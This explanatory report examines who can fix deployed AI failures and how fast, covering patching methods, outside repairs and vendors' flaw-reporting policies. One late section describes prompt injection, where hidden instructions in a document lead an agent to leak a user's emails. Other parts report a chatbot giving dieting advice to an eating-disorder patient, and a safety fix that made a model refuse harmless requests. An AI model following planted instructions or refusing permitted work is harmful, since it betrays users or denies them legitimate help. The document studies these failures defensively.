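# Vendor control of fixes and the speed of correcting deployed AI failures

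## What does it mean that only the vendor can fix an AI system?

Organizations such as hospitals, banks and charities often pay for access to an AI model and build it into their own services. They answer to their patients or customers for the results, but the company that developed the model keeps control of it. As a result, the people who notice an error often can't fix it. Makers of tractors, cars and medical devices have kept similar control over repairs, and there is much the same dispute in those industries about whether a seller's exclusive control slows fixes down, makes them better, or both.

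In London, a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited by letter to a diabetic eye screening, although he had no diabetes. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reported that his medical record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool that the company Anima Health supplies to general practices. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary listed chest pain from likely angina, type 2 diabetes and several drugs with doses. It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City. A doctor who trusted that record in an emergency could have treated him for diseases he did not have. A staff member had noticed the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version by accident. A representative of Britain's National Health Service attributed the case to one-off human error, while another health service employee called such slips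 "fairly inevitable" when the software gets a summary completely wrong.

Both can be right, and they call for different fixes. The practice could correct the record, check summaries more carefully or stop using Annie. It had no evident way to change the model so that it would stop summarizing a letter about tonsillitis as heart disease. Only Anima Health could do that, or another firm if Annie runs on that firm's model. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

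Anima Health is the vendor here, the company that develops the system and controls changes to it. The practice is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, and the staff member reading the summaries is the user. The patient was a bystander, because he never used Annie himself. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that the people harmed by AI incidents are often not the system's users. A bystander has no contract with the vendor and may not know that a vendor exists.

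### Flaws, incidents and two kinds of remedy

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes flaws from incidents. A flaw, such as Annie's capacity to invent a diagnosis, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. An incident, such as the screening letter, is an event that has already caused harm, loss or such a breach. One flaw can produce thousands of incidents, or none that anyone records.

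Remedies can likewise be mitigations, which reduce the harm but leave the cause in place, or root fixes, which remove the cause. Some of the fast remedies applied to Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered to people seeking help, may have been only mitigations. Researchers had designed Tessa to choose among prewritten answers. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, added a feature in 2022 that could generate new ones. In May 2023 Tessa advised a woman with a history of eating disorders to maintain a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots.

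That was quick and needed nobody's permission, but it left NEDA without the whole service. NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had made the change without the charity's knowledge or approval, while Cass's founder said the contract covered it. The founder also said that when NEDA had flagged a bad generated answer earlier that year, Cass dealt with it "right away". Months later Tessa was giving diet tips. Most likely, Cass had responded quickly but corrected only that answer and not the flaw behind it, though its account has too little detail to settle this.

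### Six stages between the harm and the fix

Time to correction has to run from the first harm or first report to a fix that works for the people affected. It has six stages: noticing the failure, reporting it, diagnosing it, making the fix, testing the fix, and getting it to everyone affected. These stages are adapted from *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of security holes in ordinary software.

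Anyone can notice a failure. Vendors run automated monitors over their systems, but these miss many failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Deployers also have trouble detecting failures. Staff of the US veterans' health system were using general-purpose chat tools to draft clinical notes when the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the health system had no way to tag or trace the notes that AI had written. A doctor there might spot one bad note, but nobody could readily find a pattern across many of them.

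Outsiders can also report failures, but a report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that even experienced researchers struggle to learn where to send a report, and that recipients do not by default pass reports on to other affected companies. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring the deployer of a high-risk system to notify the provider (roughly, the vendor) of a serious incident before notifying the authorities (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). Other reporting channels do not go through the vendor. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such a network can collect reports and issue warnings, but it can't retrain the systems involved.

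Diagnosis is the first stage that perhaps only the vendor can complete. An outsider can show that a model fails, and on which inputs, but finding out why may require the model's internals, its training data or the vendor's logs. The vendor also needs information from the deployer, who knows what the system was doing when it went wrong. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the location and the product or website through which the person reached it, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. Some of the delay at this stage therefore comes from missing information rather than unwillingness to act.

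With a hosted model, one that runs on the vendor's servers, only the vendor can fix an underlying fault in the model itself. Everyone else has to work around the fault. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an organisation running a compromised AI system may have to contain the affected connections, switch off applications and coordinate with the provider.

Users can also try to correct the model themselves. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested what happens when someone corrects a clinical AI system partway through a case. A bare rejection repaired the error about a quarter of the time, while a structured correction stating the problem, the right action and the clinical reason repaired it 73.6% of the time. But only 56.0% of cases ended with the error gone, a defensible decision and no potentially unsafe element. The system often kept applying the correction after the evidence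 had changed. Even a perfect correction of this kind repairs only one case and leaves the model unchanged for the next patient.

The vendor tests an update before release, and a deployer can usually test it only after it arrives. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical hospital. A company releases an update that improves its dictation software overall but mistranscribes a few medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. The errors enter patient records. A second company's model, which uses those records to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), then begins to underestimate patients' risk. The hospital sees the sepsis model failing, but the cause is the first company's dictation update.

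AI differs most from ordinary software at the last stage. In CERT/CC's scheme, the vendor prepares the patch and the deployer installs it, so a fix can go unused for months because a customer hasn't installed it. The vendor of a hosted model does both. If it replaces the model for everyone, it removes the installation delay but also the customer's chance to refuse the change.

### Why nobody else can do it

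"Only the vendor can fix it" can mean three different things, and each calls for a different cure.

"Only the vendor can fix it" may mean that the deployer is technically unable to fix the system because it has no copy of the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), the code or the logs.

The barrier to outside repair may be legal. A contract can forbid alteration, and US copyright law can put a repairer at risk for breaking a digital lock. *An Emergent Legal Right to Repair Electronic Devices*, in Communications of the ACM, discusses this problem and the exemptions the Copyright Office has made for repair. Regulation can also be a barrier. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system triggers a new assessment if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance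 or alters its purpose. The US medical regulator, the FDA, lets makers of AI devices set out in advance which changes they expect to make and how they will control them. A vendor with such a plan can make the planned changes quickly, while a hospital that wanted to retrain the device itself would start without one.

The barrier may instead be practical. Even where no lock or prohibition prevents a repair, the customer may have nobody who can do it. Hopkins and colleagues point out that few companies have the datasets, specialised hardware and researchers to develop and maintain the largest models. This barrier is easy to overlook, but it would remain if the others were removed. If a law gave every clinic its vendor's weights, most clinics would still be unable to fix their systems unless independent repairers emerged to serve them.

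How much each barrier applies depends on where the model is stored. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. AI built into a machine is an in-between case, since the owner has a copy of the software but may be unable to open it.

| Stage | Hosted model | Open-weight model | AI built into a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone, usually the operator first |
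| Reporting | Anyone, to the vendor | Anyone, though the deployer may be the one who has to act | The owner, to a dealer or the maker |
| Diagnosis | Outsiders from inputs and outputs; the vendor from the inside | Anyone with the skill | The maker, and those with its diagnostic tools |
| Making a root fix | The vendor | Anyone with skill, data and computing power | Usually the maker |
| Testing | The vendor before release, deployers after | Whoever made the fix, then each deployer | The maker, sometimes with a regulator's review |
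| Reaching everyone | The vendor, centrally | Each deployer separately | The maker remotely, or dealers one machine at a time |

Open weights remove the technical barrier to fixing a model without the vendor, but they make it harder to get a fix to every deployed copy. If the original developer corrects a flaw, the copies running in other people's data centres stay unchanged until somebody replaces them.

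### The tractor, and how far it goes

Economists call the market for new tractors the foremarket. The aftermarket is the market for what the owner needs later, such as parts, repairs and software updates. A manufacturer can leave the aftermarket open to any mechanic, or steer the work to an authorized-service network of dealers it permits and equips to do repairs. Open aftermarkets were once normal. The legal scholar Aaron Perzanowski told a committee of the US Congress that every early Ford came with a toolkit and a manual for basic fixes. Software in the machine made it easier for manufacturers to restrict repairs. Communications of the ACM's *Fighting for the Right to Repair* lists digital locks, restrictive licences, cryptic diagnostic codes and opaque designs among the ways they do this. Even if there is a good mechanic nearby, a farmer whose tractor stops on an error code in harvest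 week may have to wait for a dealer's technician.

The buyer of an AI system also commits first and discovers the need for repairs later, when leaving has become expensive. Hopkins and colleagues write that changing providers can involve retraining and re-evaluating models, rebuilding engineering workflows, and retraining staff. A vendor loses less by delaying a fix when its customers can't easily leave.

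A dealer charges for each repair, but subscribers to a hosted model mostly get corrections as part of the service, so an AI vendor has less repair income to protect. If it prevents others from fixing the system, its reasons are probably secrecy, safety or control of the product.

The bigger difference is scale. A worn bearing or a botched repair affects one tractor, while a flaw in a hosted model affects everyone who uses it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that OpenAI put the daily users of ChatGPT Health, its health-advice tool, at about 40 million within weeks of release. It also reports serious concerns about the tool's safeguards for suicidal users. One good correction could reach all of those people at once, which no dealer network can do for tractors. A car recall comes closer, because every vehicle shares the defect, but owners often still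 have to bring the cars in. A bad correction can spread just as widely, and Hopkins and colleagues cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded millions of travellers in July 2024.

A hosted model has no obvious equivalent of an independent mechanic, because an outsider who altered the shared model would alter it for every other customer too. Those customers want different things. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells BB guns, whose chatbot refuses ordinary questions about them because the model's developer disallows the topic. Independent repair becomes possible only if the vendor keeps a separate version for a customer or lets customers change a layer on top of the model, and the vendor decides whether to do either.

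### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that exclusive control delays correction, because no rival can offer a faster fix and reports wait behind whatever the vendor cares about more. The other is that exclusive control improves fixes, because the vendor knows the whole system and can test a change properly, while outsiders break things they don't understand. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the second argument about engines, contending that owners who modify them for speed almost always make them less safe to operate.

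Hopkins and colleagues consider an imaginary hospital that buys everything from one supplier. They predict that repairs may be more tractable, because a single firm controls every component, but may also come late, be incomplete, or be aimed at the broad customer base while a local harm persists. These predictions are compatible, and they are based on reasoning rather than measurements.

Epic's sepsis model shows how hard it is to tell from a single case whether an outsider would have fixed a system faster, or worse, than its vendor. In June 2021 researchers reported, from the records of nearly 30,000 patients in University of Michigan hospitals, that the model from Epic, a large vendor of medical records software, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms. Epic later released a new model built on an updated definition of sepsis. It said in Becker's Hospital Review's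 *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that it had started work in February 2021, before the criticism appeared. This looks like a thorough repair that hospitals waited a long time for. Epic also said that customers had always been able to tailor the old model, so its control was not complete.

Comparisons could better show how vendor control affects repair. The best would follow the same flaw through a hosted model and an open-weight one, stage by stage, then count how often the failure came back and how many new faults the fix introduced. If that isn't possible, researchers could compare repairs before and after a change in the law or a court order opens a repair market. Vendor control is causing delay if reports sit untouched while a deployer already has a working remedy. The delay has a benefit if the extra weeks go into testing and the vendor's fixes then hold where other people's fail.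 Records for AI are sparse, so most of the measured evidence on repair comes from ordinary software and from machines. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them.

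## How is a faulty AI system corrected, and who can do it?

A company can correct some AI failures in minutes, while others take months. The quick corrections mostly change the parts of the system around the model, and a deployer can often make them without asking anyone. The slow ones change the model's weights, which the vendor of a hosted model does not share.

### From the off switch to a new model

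The quickest remedy is to switch off whatever is failing. Anyone who runs the product can do this within minutes of deciding to, without knowing the cause.
Switching off more of the product also removes more of what still works. NEDA could only take down its entire eating-disorder chatbot, Tessa. Cass, which had added the feature that generated new answers, could presumably have disabled that feature and left the prewritten answers running.

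If a failure began with an update, the vendor can roll back to the earlier version by reloading its weights and settings. This needs no diagnosis, but it doesn't help if the earlier version has the same flaw, and users lose whatever the update improved. In the imaginary hospital that Hopkins and colleagues describe, a rollback of the dictation software would restore the few medical terms that the update had spoiled but bring back the errors it had removed. A customer of a hosted model can go back only while the vendor still offers the old version, whereas someone running an open-weight model can keep the old files indefinitely.

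Standing instructions, also called a system prompt, are text that the model receives ahead of every conversation, such as an order never to give diet advice. Vendors write their own and usually let deployers add more, so either can try to change the model's behaviour in minutes, but the model may not comply. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction "Generate safe responses" on Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta. The instruction reduced the share of deliberately difficult prompts that produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries from 99.2% to 83.1%. The test was harsh, since the instruction was crude and this version of Llama-2 had not been trained to follow instructions. Three models that had been trained to do so improved more, with a standing instruction reducing their compliance with harmful requests from between 68% and 70% to between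 28.1% and 57.4%. A longer, more careful instruction to a current model would probably do better, though it could also make the model refuse requests it should answer.

A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks or replaces text that fails. It needs no access to the weights, so a deployer can add one. *DeepSeek R1 0528*, Microsoft's catalogue page for a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, recommends that customers run Microsoft's content filter alongside the model, because researchers had found DeepSeek R1 less aligned than other models. Connecting a ready-made filter may take hours, and building one for an unusual failure takes longer. Filters block some harmless text, and they miss errors that look normal. Annie's summary of the tonsillitis patient read like an ordinary medical record, so a filter would have had to compare it with the hospital's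 letter to catch the invented diabetes.

Other corrections alter how the model itself responds. A learned patch adds a small set of trained numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on many examples of the right behaviour, which changes the weights. It requires access to the weights, good examples and enough computing power, and it can damage abilities unrelated to the fault. Some vendors sell fine-tuning of their hosted models. The customer gets a private variant, but the vendor decides which models can be fine-tuned and what the customer may train them to do.

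Replacing the model is the slowest option, but it may be the only fix when the fault comes from the original training data or the design. Epic replaced its sepsis model. Arif and colleagues wrote in 2025 that vendors typically released major versions once or twice a year. A new model can disrupt the instructions, filters and working habits that deployers built around the old one, so they have to test everything again.

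| Correction | Access it needs | Time for the technical work | What it can break | Who besides the vendor could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a feature | Control of the product | Minutes | Everything the feature did well | A deployer, though often only by stopping the whole service |
| Returning to an earlier version | The old weights and settings | Minutes to hours | Improvements since that version | Anyone with a saved open-weight copy; customers of a hosted model if the vendor still offers the old version |
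| Changing standing instructions | The text ahead of each conversation | Minutes to hours | Unrelated answers; the model may ignore the change | A deployer, or a repairer working for one |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | The text going in or out | Hours to weeks | Harmless requests and answers | A deployer or an independent repairer |
| Adding a learned patch | The weights for training, and a way to insert the patch | Hours, plus testing | Fluency, knowledge and earlier fixes | A skilled repairer of an open-weight model |
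| Further training | The weights or the vendor's training service | Days to weeks | Other abilities and earlier safeguards | A repairer with data and computing power |
| Building a new model | Training data, researchers and large computing resources | Months | Whatever deployers built around the old model | Another developer; a deployer can switch to its model |

These times are rough estimates for the technical work alone. Noticing the failure, agreeing that it is one and approving the change can take far longer than the repair.

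### Safety policy patching

Vendors of ordinary software issue small patches between major versions. Arif and colleagues, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM Research, tried to do the same for language models with a method called safety policy patching. A language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a long list of numbers. In the version of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, each list holds 4,096 numbers. The patch is 50 extra lists placed in front of the user's text, as if 50 more tokens stood there, but these lists don't correspond to real words. Together they hold about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the size of the model.

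Training changes only the numbers in the patch, P, and leaves the model's own weights, θ, fixed. For prompts x and desired answers y, the goal is to find the P that minimises −Σ log p(y | [P; x]; θ), which makes the desired answers as probable as possible. These answers come from a safer model, which for Llama-2 was a version that other researchers had already trained to be less toxic.

Next the researchers train the patch by direct preference optimisation, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the safer model and one from the faulty model. They adjust P to make the safe answer more likely, relative to the faulty model's answer, than it is under the unpatched model. They keep only pairs in which the safe answer scores no more than 0.5 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 and the two scores differ by more than 0.3. The method uses both imitation and preference training because imitation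 alone gave fluent text that was nearly as toxic as before, while preference training alone cut toxicity but garbled the prose.

With the patch, the share of difficult prompts that drew toxic text from Llama-2 at least once in 25 tries fell from 99.2% to 12.5%, compared with 46.7% for the safer model that had supplied the examples. Llama-3 improved less, from 98.3% to 45.8%. The gains also carried over to a second set of prompts that the researchers had not used in training. In another test, the researchers first made three models too compliant, and the patch then cut their compliance with harmful requests from around 70% to zero.

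A model that refused every request would also score zero on that test, so the score alone doesn't show that the model works well. The researchers also used the same automatic classifier to select the toxicity training pairs and to score the results, and they did the same with another classifier for harmful requests. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the classifiers' quirks. All the models were small by current standards, with at most 13 billion weights.

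The savings in time and size are easier to accept. Arif and colleagues trained the Llama-2 patch on 1,079 examples in about 1.7 hours of graphics processor time, compared with roughly 96 hours for the safer model. The patch takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. They also compared the patch with LoRA, a common method that inserts larger trainable pieces inside the model's layers. LoRA reduced toxicity by 73%, slightly more than the patch's 69%, but it slowed the model's answers by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch.

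An independent repairer could use this method on an open-weight model. The safer model can come from a different vendor and have a different design. Patching Llama-2 with examples from Aya-23, a model by the company Cohere, made it less toxic than patching it with examples from Llama-2's own safer version.

A customer of a hosted model normally can't use the patch. The patch consists of 50 lists of numbers that don't correspond to any words, and the customer can send only text, which the vendor's software converts into embeddings. The customer can't train the patch either, because that requires using the model's weights to calculate how each small change to the patch would alter the answer. Arif and colleagues' statement that their method needs only "black-box access", meaning the ability to send prompts and read answers, refers to the safer model, not the one under repair. In their scenario,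 the vendor makes the patch and sends it to customers who run the model themselves. The vendor of a hosted model could also choose to train and attach patches for individual customers.

### Repairs by outsiders

People outside the vendor have repaired released models, and several vendors have accepted the repairs. In January 2025, Daniel and Michael Han, brothers who maintain Unsloth, a free tool for running and training models, reported four bugs in Microsoft's open-weight model Phi-4. In *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes*, Daniel and Michael (2025) traced stray text at the end of answers to a wrong setting for the end-of-turn marker. Phi-4 also used the same marker to end text and to fill empty space during training, which could teach a customised version never to stop. A third bug made the software start a reply when nobody had asked for one. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, the developer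 Willison (2025) wrote that he had noticed the stray markers in his own experiments a few days earlier but learned the cause only from the Hans.

Unsloth's evidence that the fixes worked was thin. It consisted of user reports and a public leaderboard on which Unsloth's version, which also included a conversion to a different model format, matched or beat Microsoft's. Microsoft then ran its own checks. In *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, gugarosa explained on Microsoft's behalf that the company wanted to be sure the fixes did not reduce the model's capabilities. Microsoft later merged the changes into the official release.

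Not everyone had waited for Microsoft to fix Phi-4. In *Update*, eleius asked whether a converted copy of the model needed the new changes, and the copy's maintainer replied that it already included most of them. In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, another user complained that Microsoft had taken almost a month and that many people now had a faulty copy they would probably never update.

Unsloth's *Mistral 3.5* (2026) describes a similar repair that year, when Unsloth worked with the French company Mistral on a fault in Mistral Medium 3.5 that affected several of the programs people use to run it. Changing one setting from 1 to 0 fixed the fault, and Mistral added the correction to its official files. Compressed and customised copies don't update themselves, so a pinned notice on the model's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, covers what the change means for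 them. Unsloth says it has also helped fix bugs in other models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

These were mostly repairs to the settings and software around a model, so they were easy to make and the vendors had no reason to object. Changing what a model has learned is much harder, and the vendor may not want the change. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, evaded questions on topics that are sensitive in China or gave official-sounding answers. The search company Perplexity retrained it to answer them. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts that had triggered censored responses. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that human reviewers and language models judged the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples, and that its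 mathematics and reasoning stayed on a par with the original's.

Perplexity was assessing its own work. Microsoft, which had made a rival repair of the same model, provided a partial outside check. In *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek R1 on about 350,000 examples concerning blocked topics and 110,000 concerning safety, then tested the original and both repaired versions on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. Microsoft's version answered 99.3% and Perplexity's 99.1%, while the original answered fewer than half. Perplexity's repair therefore achieved its main purpose, though Microsoft rated its answers as less relevant because many of them followed a template. Microsoft's version also produced harmful content less than half as often as either of the others. Microsoft had a product to promote and used its own language model to grade relevance, so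 its ranking of the two repairs is less trustworthy than its finding that both work.

DeepSeek has not announced that it adopted either version. It operates under Chinese rules on political content and probably didn't regard the refusals as a fault, so faster work at DeepSeek would not have helped a customer who did. Open weights let that customer use another company's corrected version, but only because two well-funded companies were willing to retrain a model with 671 billion weights. Open weights also let outsiders remove safeguards that most people would want to keep.

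### Why a fix is hard to check

A programmer can usually check the repair of an ordinary bug by rerunning the input that caused it, but a language model may answer the same input differently each time, so one good answer is weak evidence that a fix worked. If a model says something dangerous once in every 100 tries and a fix does nothing, a tester who repeats the question 25 times still has a 78% chance of seeing no failure. To be 95% confident that the failure happens less than once in 1,000 tries, the tester needs about 3,000 answers in a row without a failure.

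The wording and language of a question also matter. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 censored prompts it had refused in English less often when they were translated into other languages, and least often in Farsi. Someone who tested a repair in only one language could easily misjudge how well it worked.

Fixing one fault can also cause another. In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured this on the chat version of Llama-2. Attempts to trick the model into harmful answers worked 24% of the time. SafeDecoding, a technique that alters the probability of each next word, cut that to 2%. But it also raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that merely sounded alarming, such as how to "kill" a running computer program, from 8% to 80.8%. The researchers' own method stopped fewer attacks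 than SafeDecoding but improved on the original model in both respects, with 7.25% of attacks succeeding and 3.33% of harmless requests refused, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Repairers still have to test for it, because SafeDecoding would have ranked higher on a test limited to harmful requests.

More recently, Arif and colleagues found that a new fix can undo an old one. They trained a single patch for Llama-2 to reduce toxicity, then to reduce gender bias, then to handle harmful requests safely. After the toxicity training, 43% of difficult prompts still produced toxic text at least once (this patch was weaker than the one in their main test). That rose to 58% after the bias training and 85% after the training on harmful requests. By then the model handled 94% of harmful requests safely, up from 10%, so anyone who tested only the latest repair would have called it a success. When they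 trained three separate patches and averaged them, the share of prompts that produced toxic text went back to 99%, and the model handled harmful requests slightly worse than with no patch.

A patch can also do damage that the test doesn't measure. The toxicity patch barely changed the Llama models' scores on a general-knowledge exam, but it lowered Aya-23's from 49.4% to 44.0%. Arif and colleagues' bias patch eliminated gendered words from the answers of a model called Vicuna, which earned it a perfect score. But in the samples they printed, the patched model continued one sentence about a friend who likes gray and another about a friend who likes collecting by describing both friends as sociable, in almost the same words, and it mentioned neither gray nor collecting.

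Careful review by the vendor doesn't always prevent this. While Microsoft was considering the Phi-4 fixes, which outsiders had suggested, a user asked whether changing the markers might make the model stop too early or ramble, and Microsoft said it was testing for that. After Microsoft tested and approved the fixes, another outside contributor to its Phi-4 page reported that the merged version could fail to stop. The change had left only one marker as a signal to end an answer, but Phi-4 often ends short answers with a different one. After a correct reply about the capital of France, the model gave the removed marker a 72% probability and the remaining one 27%. When set to always pick the most likely token, it answered correctly and then produced unrelated text until it reached the length limit. The contributor reproduced this in two programs and proposed restoring the second marker.

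### A flaw that nobody can fully remove

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that a model will read, such as a web page, email or shared document. An AI agent that reads them while working for a user may follow them and, for example, send the user's private emails to a stranger. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that soon after OpenAI launched its AI browser, researchers manipulated it with a few words in a Google Doc. In December 2025 OpenAI compared the attack to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

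Prompt injection is hard to fix because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of tokens. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that it "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Databases had a similar weakness, and programmers dealt with it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's name as a command. Developers can label the parts of a language model's input and train the model to disregard instructions in some of them, but this only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions. The model cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users ask it to follow recipes, fill in forms and act on emails.

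Blocking one malicious prompt therefore gives little protection. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an essay by a security researcher, argues that another working prompt often appears the same day, and that calling the problem fixed gives users false confidence. The essay compares these prompts to computer viruses, which security firms share and block without claiming to have repaired the operating system. OpenAI similarly trained an AI attacker to search for new injections, and it uses the results to respond faster. The attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not. Charlie Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, told Nolan that such testing catches obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place.

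An independent repairer with full access to the weights would face the same difficulty, so a long list of unsolved prompt injections doesn't by itself show that vendors are slow or that exclusive control is to blame. Vendor control matters more for limiting the damage. For example, an agent can't leak a user's email if it can't open it. OpenAI offers a mode in which its browser works without the user's passwords, and another in which the user must confirm sensitive steps such as payments. A deployer can use such controls to reduce the danger the same day, but if the vendor doesn't provide them, the deployer has to wait for the vendor to add them or stop using the agent for that work.

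## Can outsiders diagnose an AI failure and get it accepted for repair?

Outsiders can often show that a hosted model fails, and sometimes work out why, but repair depends on the vendor accepting their report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw. Many of the rest reject reports of the kinds of failure that ordinary users are most likely to encounter.

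### What outsiders can find out

Customers of a hosted model usually see only its answers, but some outsiders have learned more. Longpre and colleagues print a sample report describing how researchers recovered the final layer of weights from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the company's ordinary paid interface. The researchers used one feature that reveals the probabilities of possible next tokens and another that lets customers shift those probabilities. From many answers, they calculated how many numbers each model uses internally to represent a token (1,024 and 2,048). This is far less than someone would need to know to explain why a model gives bad medical advice, and a vendor can end this kind of inspection by withdrawing the two features.

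### From the finder to the engineer

Suppose a nurse notices a hospital's chatbot recommending the wrong dose. The nurse tells the hospital, and the hospital tells the company that sold it the chatbot. That company may have built its product on another firm's model, which it can't change. Piao and colleagues point out that people who find flaws often don't know which model a product uses, so they can't report the flaws directly to its developer. The researchers recommend that application vendors either forward such reports or disclose whose models they depend on.

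When a report arrives, someone at the vendor checks whether it is in scope, meaning that it concerns a kind of problem the vendor has agreed to consider. Staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the fault, judging how serious it is and looking for earlier reports of it. Some vendors pay a platform such as Bugcrowd to help with this. Only after triage does the report go to people who can change the product, and it may reach the wrong ones. Software engineers can repair a faulty login page, but a fault in the model's weights may need the team that trains the model.

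A reported flaw can remain unfixed even if no one decides to leave it in place. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several vendors that a single invisible character could disrupt their commercial language models. The researchers got little response, and most of the vendors did not introduce a fix at the time.

### What vendors agree to look at

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh drew their sample from Gartner, a market research firm that lists products in nine AI categories. They looked for each vendor's reporting policy on its website, through web searches and on platforms that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Two of them separately classified 100 passages from the policies that mentioned AI and agreed closely, scoring 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The team also used archived pages to trace how those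 policies changed up to August 2025.

Piao and colleagues found that 96 of the 264 vendors had no channel for reporting security problems, not even an email address. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, just 8% lacked a channel and 48% mentioned AI flaws, whereas 68% of the vendors of data science and machine learning platforms had no channel. The researchers think many of the missing channels belong to young companies that have put growth ahead of security procedures.

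Policies that do mention AI vary widely in what they accept. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, a hallucination is a false statement the model makes up, and model extraction means copying a model by querying it.

| Kind of flaw | Policy mentions that accept it | Policy mentions that exclude it | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
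| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are easy to misread because they count only the policies that mention the flaw in question. Three vendors expressly accept jailbreaks, which is 27% of those that mention jailbreaking but only about 1% of the 264 vendors. Only seven policies mention hallucination, so one more vendor changing its position would double the share.

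Whether a vendor accepts a flaw probably depends on both how easily an engineer can verify it and whom it harms. Ease of verification is the simpler explanation and covers more of the table, because an engineer can check whether data leaked, whereas people may disagree about whether an answer was harmful. Self-interest could explain why vendors accept model extraction, which threatens their own property, and exclude hallucinations, which mostly harm whoever relies on them. But improper access to data harms customers too, and every policy that mentions it accepts it. Vendors were also slow to mention model extraction, despite their own interest in preventing it. Google and Microsoft were the first to put it expressly in scope, in 2023, seven years after researchers published the first such attack.

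Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors (17%) tell people how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, invite such reports and explain what they want, while 29 only add AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, send people with AI problems to a separate channel that pays no reward. The 115 silent vendors (44%) accept security reports, but their policies don't address AI. The last 103 (39%) are classed as restrictive. Ninety-six of these have no reporting channel, and only seven, such as Tripadvisor, expressly reject reports about AI.

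A vendor's policy also doesn't always match what it repairs. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, was one of the silent vendors, but it had patched a flaw that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection. Other vendors may accept AI reports under general wording or fix problems that their own staff find. The study can't show how often that happens because it examined policies, not what happened to individual reports.

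The researchers then compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, for a total of 41%, but only about 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and to inputs designed to confuse a model, which accounted for less than 10% of the incidents. The database relies heavily on news reports, which are more likely to cover offensive chatbots than quiet thefts. This somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, but the gap between 41% and 5% is too wide for it to be the whole explanation.

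### When is "out of scope" a fair answer?

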